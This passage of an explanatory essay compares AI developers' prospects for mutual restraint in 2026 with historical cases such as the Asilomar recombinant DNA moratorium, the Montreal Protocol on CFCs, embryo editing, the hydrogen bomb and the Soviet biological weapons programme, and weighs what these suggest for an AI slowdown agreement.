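| Legal cover | No exemption, an administration opposed to granting one, and a lawsuit with no reported ruling | Congress, the administration and the courts |
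| Global reach | A planned US–China channel for reporting incidents, but no limit on development | Governments together |

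## When other fields held back together

People in other fields have sometimes been better at holding back together than the AI developers were in 2026. In 1974 biologists stopped doing certain genetic experiments, and from 1987 governments phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. For years scientists refrained from making genetically edited babies, until one of them did. Other attempts at restraint failed outright. The United States built the hydrogen bomb against its own advisers' recommendation, and the Soviet Union ran a vast biological weapons programme despite a treaty that banned it.

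In each case, people treated something as beyond their control, such as a rival's plans or what customers would pay. Some of them turned out to be wrong once enough people acted together.

### Biologists and recombinant DNA

*Recombinant DNA* is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different sources. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing to put genes from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumours in hamsters. Another biologist, Robert Pollack, telephoned Berg to object (Fredrickson, 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*). Berg consulted colleagues and postponed that part of the experiment.

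Berg's decision set his group back considerably and did little to stop anyone else. Janet Mertz, the student whose project it was, soon helped find a very easy way of joining DNA, but she destroyed the hybrid molecules she made instead of putting them into bacteria. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, argues that this gave an opportunity to Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who used the technique to clone genes that didn't come from tumour viruses, and later secured the patents. By 1974, according to Time's *Doomsday*, some of the scientists requesting materials for such work were planning the same kind of experiment that Berg had given up.

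In April 1974 Berg and six colleagues met to discuss the danger. They first thought of holding a conference the following February, but realised that somebody might do the riskiest experiments before then. So they wrote a public letter. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974), Berg, David Baltimore and nine others asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment. One type would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. The signatories admitted that nobody had demonstrated a risk, and that waiting would delay some worthwhile science.

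The signatories included Cohen and Boyer, who had a great deal to gain by carrying on, so scientists who feared being overtaken could see that the leaders of the field had stopped too. Roy Curtiss, a biologist in Alabama, sent hundreds of colleagues a 16-page memorandum pledging to abandon experiments he had already begun. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls the moratorium "universally observed". Nobody inspected laboratories, though, so this can only mean that no violation came to light.

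The pause lasted seven months. In February 1975 about 150 scientists from 13 countries met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide what should follow it. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) reported in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* that most work could resume, with stronger containment for riskier experiments. The rules would start strict and change as evidence came in. Scientists would still defer a few experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous microbes. Only four or five people voted against the statement, including James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter.

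The next day a committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most American research of this kind, adopted the statement as interim rules. According to Fredrickson, the restrictions were not substantially relaxed until the end of 1978.

The biologists gave up fairly little by holding back, because they could do many of the same experiments in weakened bacteria. For one level of risk, the NIH required strains of which only about one cell in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. The NIH could also withdraw a scientist's funding. The biologists also worried about what legislators would do if scientists did nothing. *Trust in Science*, a 2017 paper on gene editing, quotes Berg's recollection that they feared a public debate would bring "crippling restrictions".

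Money put the rules under strain. Stanford applied for a patent on gene cloning in November 1974, during the pause. In early 1977, Yi reports, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, who were racing to clone the insulin gene, used a carrier that the NIH had not yet certified. They kept working with the results for weeks after discovering the violation, and later destroyed them. The breach became public through rumours and a reporter's questions. An observer in Boyer's laboratory thought that not knowing the rules was "almost chic" among the young scientists there.

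Boyer's new company, Genentech, found a legal way round the rules, which were strictest for natural animal genes. It built an artificial insulin gene, and by September 1978 its bacteria were making human insulin. Jared Kaplan expected AI developers to find a similar way round a limit on perplexity.

Baltimore had opened the Asilomar conference by ruling out discussion of two subjects, the genetic engineering of people and military uses of the new techniques. Excluding these subjects, which both later proved harder to agree on, must have made it easier to reach agreement in three and a half days.

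### DuPont and the ozone layer

Manufacturers once used chemicals called chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 two chemists suggested that chlorine from CFCs would damage the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet radiation. DuPont, the largest producer, promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat. Meanwhile it argued that the science was too uncertain to justify restrictions and that they would cost the economy too much.

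The United States acted first and largely alone. American companies began removing CFCs from spray cans in 1975, and the government banned most such uses in 1978, but European producers kept selling CFCs. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) cites an estimate that American manufacturers lost 20 per cent of the world market as a result. By the mid-1980s, growth in other uses had more than offset the reduction in spray cans. A DuPont executive could have argued, with good evidence, that restraint by one country merely helped its competitors.

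DuPont also treated the price of substitutes as fixed. Its scientists had identified several substitutes by the late 1970s, but all were too toxic or too expensive, and in the early 1980s the company stopped paying for the research. Richard Heckert, later its chairman, wrote that the substitutes "could never hope to compete". This was true as long as anyone could buy cheap CFCs. No single company could change that, but governments could, by limiting CFCs everywhere.

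In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The next year two DuPont scientists calculated that rising CFC production would significantly reduce ozone, and in September 1986 DuPont publicly supported worldwide limits. Maxwell and Briscoe call this the critical moment in the controversy. Customers now had to expect possible shortages, and the industry had told governments it could develop substitutes within about five years.

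DuPont had good commercial reasons to change sides. Its main CFCs had become barely profitable, and strict American rules looked likely whatever it did. It expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, with fewer competitors able to make them. Michael Parr, a DuPont manager, later said in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker* that in this industry "you make money at the beginning and the end of a life cycle".

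In September 1987 the United States and 22 other countries signed the Montreal Protocol. According to the EPA's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals (to 1993)* (1993), they promised to halve production of certain CFCs by 1998. The political scientist Falkner (2005) considers the protocol a partial and in many ways unsatisfactory solution that became effective only because governments later strengthened it.

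DuPont still didn't want to stop altogether. *Du Pont*, a critical paper from Greenpeace, records that when three senators asked the company to stop, Heckert replied on 4 March 1988 that it stood by its 1975 promise. He meant that the evidence wasn't yet strong enough. Later that month, an international panel reported that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere. Three weeks after refusing the senators, DuPont announced that it would give up CFCs as substitutes became available, according to the timeline *Additional Dates of Interest*.

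DuPont has since described this decision as voluntary and unilateral, and it came two years before governments agreed to a full phase-out in London in 1990. But Maxwell and Briscoe found that company officials already expected the new findings to bring faster regulation and wanted credit for moving first.

Cheating was fairly easy to notice because fewer than half a dozen large companies dominated production, and the industry already had a reliable system for reporting output. CFCs can also be detected in the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years. Researchers used data from monitoring stations to trace much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell again. The treaty also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that hadn't joined, so a country gained less by refusing to sign.

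The American spray-can ban and the Montreal Protocol restricted the same chemicals. The ban moved production abroad, while the treaty, once strengthened, nearly ended it. This is an unusually clear example of parties together controlling something that one of them could not control alone. It is weaker evidence that companies will make large sacrifices, because the biggest company expected to profit.

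### Edited embryos

By 2015 CRISPR, a cheap method of editing genes, had made it realistic to change an embryo's DNA in ways that the child would pass on to its own children. A group of scientists, including Baltimore and Berg, publicly asked their colleagues not to try this yet. *Trust in Science* notes that they deliberately invoked Asilomar. Dozens of countries already prohibited such editing. An international summit that December concluded that it would be irresponsible to go ahead until the safety questions were answered and society broadly agreed.

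In November 2018 a Chinese scientist, He Jiankui, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child with edited genes was born later. Several foreign scientists had known of his plans and said nothing in public. The call for restraint included no way to detect someone working quietly in a hospital, and by the time his work became public, nobody could undo it.

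The breach didn't start a race. Scientists around the world condemned He Jiankui, a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and China later made implanting edited embryos a crime. By 2025 nobody had publicly confirmed another such birth. Grace considers genetically modifying people a notable example of an economically valuable technology that countries have barely pursued, even though it could make them more competitive and they have no explicit agreement to hold back.

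Editing embryos may not have been very tempting, though, because it was still error-prone and most parents who want to avoid passing on a genetic disease can have embryos screened instead. A better test of the field's restraint will come if editing becomes safe and offers parents something that screening can't. In 2025 several American start-ups were already openly seeking money to develop embryo editing.

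### The hydrogen bomb

After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, some American scientists and officials wanted to respond with a hydrogen bomb, which could be about a thousand times as powerful as the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. That October, the government's General Advisory Committee, led by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, reported that a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. The committee unanimously advised against making that effort.

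Six of the eight members who took part thought the United States should never build the bomb. In the language of AI safety policies, they wanted a unilateral commitment. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, proposed something closer to a conditional commitment, in which America would invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop the weapon. A country that broke the pledge would eventually need to test its bomb, and Fermi and Rabi thought others would very probably detect the test. American aircraft had just detected the Soviet atomic test by collecting radioactive dust.

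President Truman decided to go ahead with the hydrogen bomb on 31 January 1950, though nobody had proposed the pledge to Moscow. He reportedly asked his advisers whether the Russians could build one, and when they said yes, he said America had no choice.

Truman may have been right about the Soviet Union. Its physicists were working on a hydrogen bomb by 1948, and one of them, Andrei Sakharov, later wrote that Stalin's government would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. But how quickly the United States had to build its own was a separate question. Herbert York, a physicist who worked on the American bomb, argued in *The Advisors* (1976) that the United States could safely have waited, because it already had a large stock of atomic bombs and could have started in earnest after detecting a Soviet test. As it was, the United States tested a full hydrogen bomb in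 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a comparable design in 1955.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans countries from developing or stockpiling them, came into effect on 26 March 1975, a month after the Asilomar conference. In *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) point out that individual scientists organised the conference, while states negotiated the treaty.

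At the end of the Asilomar conference, a Soviet delegate said that a politically divided world could still have an undivided scientific community. The Soviet Union joined the treaty but secretly expanded its weapons programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. One of the programme's aims was to make the bacteria that cause plague and anthrax resistant to antibiotics, which is close to the first type of experiment that Berg's group had asked scientists to defer.

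The treaty did not provide for inspections. When anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, the Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. Western governments suspected a weapons programme but had little proof until a senior scientist defected in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted the programme in 1992. Some of its scientists later said they had assumed that America was cheating too. America was not, but without inspections it had no easy way to prove that.

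### What the successes had in common

| | Recombinant DNA | CFCs | Edited embryos | Hydrogen bomb | Soviet biological weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What people took as given** | Others would do the experiments | Customers would not pay for substitutes | Somebody would eventually try it | The Soviet Union would build one | America was cheating |
| **Who could act** | Leading scientists and their main funder | Governments and a few large producers | Scientists, clinics and governments | American and Soviet leaders | Soviet leaders; all the parties, by agreeing to inspections |
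| **First step that changed expectations** | Leading scientists stopped their own work | DuPont backed worldwide limits | Prominent scientists asked others to wait | None; nobody offered the pledge | America's renunciation helped produce a treaty, but not trust |
| **Could others see cheating?** | Sometimes, through publications and rumours | Usually, through production records and air samples | Only after the births | Probably, once someone tested a bomb | Rarely |
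| **Cost and substitute** | Months of delay; weakened bacteria | Higher prices; new chemicals | Probably low; embryo screening | A possible military disadvantage; atomic bombs | A secret weapon; nuclear weapons |
| **How long restraint lasted** | Seven months, then years of rules | Since 1987, with stricter limits over time | Broken in 2018, then mostly restored | It never began | It never began in the Soviet Union |

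In the three cases with some success, people had another way to get much of what they wanted. Military rivals arguably had one too, since both superpowers had atomic bombs, but their leaders didn't think a second-best weapon was good enough. It clearly helped in Montreal that cheating could be detected, but that ability can't be enough on its own, because Fermi and Rabi had a plausible way to detect a hydrogen bomb and nobody used it. The biologists didn't strictly need it either, as they paused for only a few months and were mostly willing.

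Military rivalry was present in both failures and in none of the successes. With so few cases, this could be a coincidence. Governments have also kept some arms agreements, so rivalry doesn't make restraint impossible. Still, this difference should worry anyone who hopes to repeat Asilomar with AI.

### A collection of resisted technologies

The nearest thing to a systematic study of how often restraint works is AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*. The project defines a *resisted temptation* as a case where someone could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but didn't pursue it, because of harms that would mostly fall on others. The researchers look for possible cases by brainstorming, asking other people and searching related writing. They then choose a promising case and answer a standard set of questions about it.

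AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists three finished cases, with rough estimates of what the world gave up:

- **Geoengineering**, such as spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet: $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by the middle of the century.
- **Nuclear power**, in the countries that restricted it: $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year.
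- **Vaccine challenge trials**, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine: $1 trillion to $10 trillion and 100,000 to a million lives in the covid pandemic.

These are very large sums, but most of the money would not have gone to the people who held back. If vaccines had arrived a month sooner, the world would have gained far more than Pfizer would have. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* calls this the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance to temptation. AI developers expect to keep much more of the value they create.

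The project still found some ways that restraint can last. Social norms are powerful when they support enforceable rules, because a company that broke the rules would lose its standing as well as pay a fine. Regulators tend to be cautious because people blame them for approving something harmful and rarely for blocking something useful. Limits on using a technology can also slow its development, since engineers get less practice. But norms can give way quickly. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering research in 2006, the number of papers on the subject grew more than twentyfold in two years.

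These cases don't give a success rate. The researchers went looking for technologies that people had resisted, so they would naturally find successes. Asilomar and Montreal have a similar problem, because people remember them for being unusual. To estimate how often restraint works, someone would have to list serious proposals to hold back a technology without first checking how they turned out, then count how many succeeded. Nobody seems to have done this.

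Some apparent restraint is just a lack of demand. The project's list of uninvestigated cases includes airships, which might have disappeared even if nobody had worried about safety. Restraint can also be a mistake. Grace's own list includes American regulators' ban on human trials of strep A vaccines, which lasted from the 1970s to the 2000s although strep A was killing 500,000 people a year worldwide.

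### How well AI fits the pattern

Frontier AI developers are nearly as few as the big CFC producers were. But open-weight models are close behind theirs, so an agreement among the leaders would soon have to include others. The ozone negotiators had the same difficulty with developing countries, whose use of CFCs was growing fast, so they set up a fund to help those countries switch to substitutes. An AI agreement might similarly offer access to the leaders' best approved models to companies or countries that held back.

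Scientists could measure CFCs in the open air, but they can't detect an AI training run that way. Without evaluators inside the companies, outsiders would learn of a secret run only after it was finished, as they did with He Jiankui's gene-editing work.

AI developers have a fast-growing business to protect, whereas the biologists of 1974 had nothing to sell yet and DuPont's main CFCs were barely profitable. The biologists also depended on one funder, the NIH, which could stop their grants, while AI developers raise private money, as Genentech did. The closest equivalent to an NIH grant may be a supply of advanced chips, which governments can already restrict.

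During a slowdown, developers would have a partial substitute for more powerful models. They can keep selling their current models and build narrower systems for medicine or engineering, which would preserve much of their revenue for a while. This would not satisfy a company or government that wants the most powerful AI to dominate its rivals, just as atomic bombs didn't satisfy Truman.

DuPont's history suggests that a developer could profit from rules that kept unsafe models off the market if it expected to be best at making safe ones. Its support for those rules would be useful even if its motives were mixed. But DuPont knew roughly which chemicals could replace CFCs before it dropped its opposition to regulating them, whereas no developer has yet shown that it can make superintelligence safe.

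Baltimore could keep military uses off the agenda at Asilomar because he was addressing academic biologists who wanted to get back to work. An AI agreement that excluded military uses would leave out some of the strongest reasons for racing.

The biologists' letter was persuasive because its signers gave up their own experiments before asking others to do the same. The AI employees' statement of July 2026 did not commit anyone to stop anything. Anthropic's six-week delay is closer to what the biologists did, although it is short and no rival has promised to match it.

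**Evidence of harm.** The ozone hole prompted governments to act before scientists had agreed on its cause. An AI accident might have a similar effect, but AI Impacts warns that public reactions are hard to predict or steer. After the Chernobyl disaster, many people concluded that countries should abandon nuclear power rather than build better reactors.

**Tolerance for failure.** Two nuclear power plants produce about twice as much waste as one, so a rule that stops most plants prevents most of the harm. AI Impacts points out that AI may be different, because a single powerful system could endanger the whole world. Restraint on embryo editing continued after one scientist ignored it, and the direct risk fell on three children, but an agreement on the most dangerous kinds of AI might fail if even one developer ignored it.
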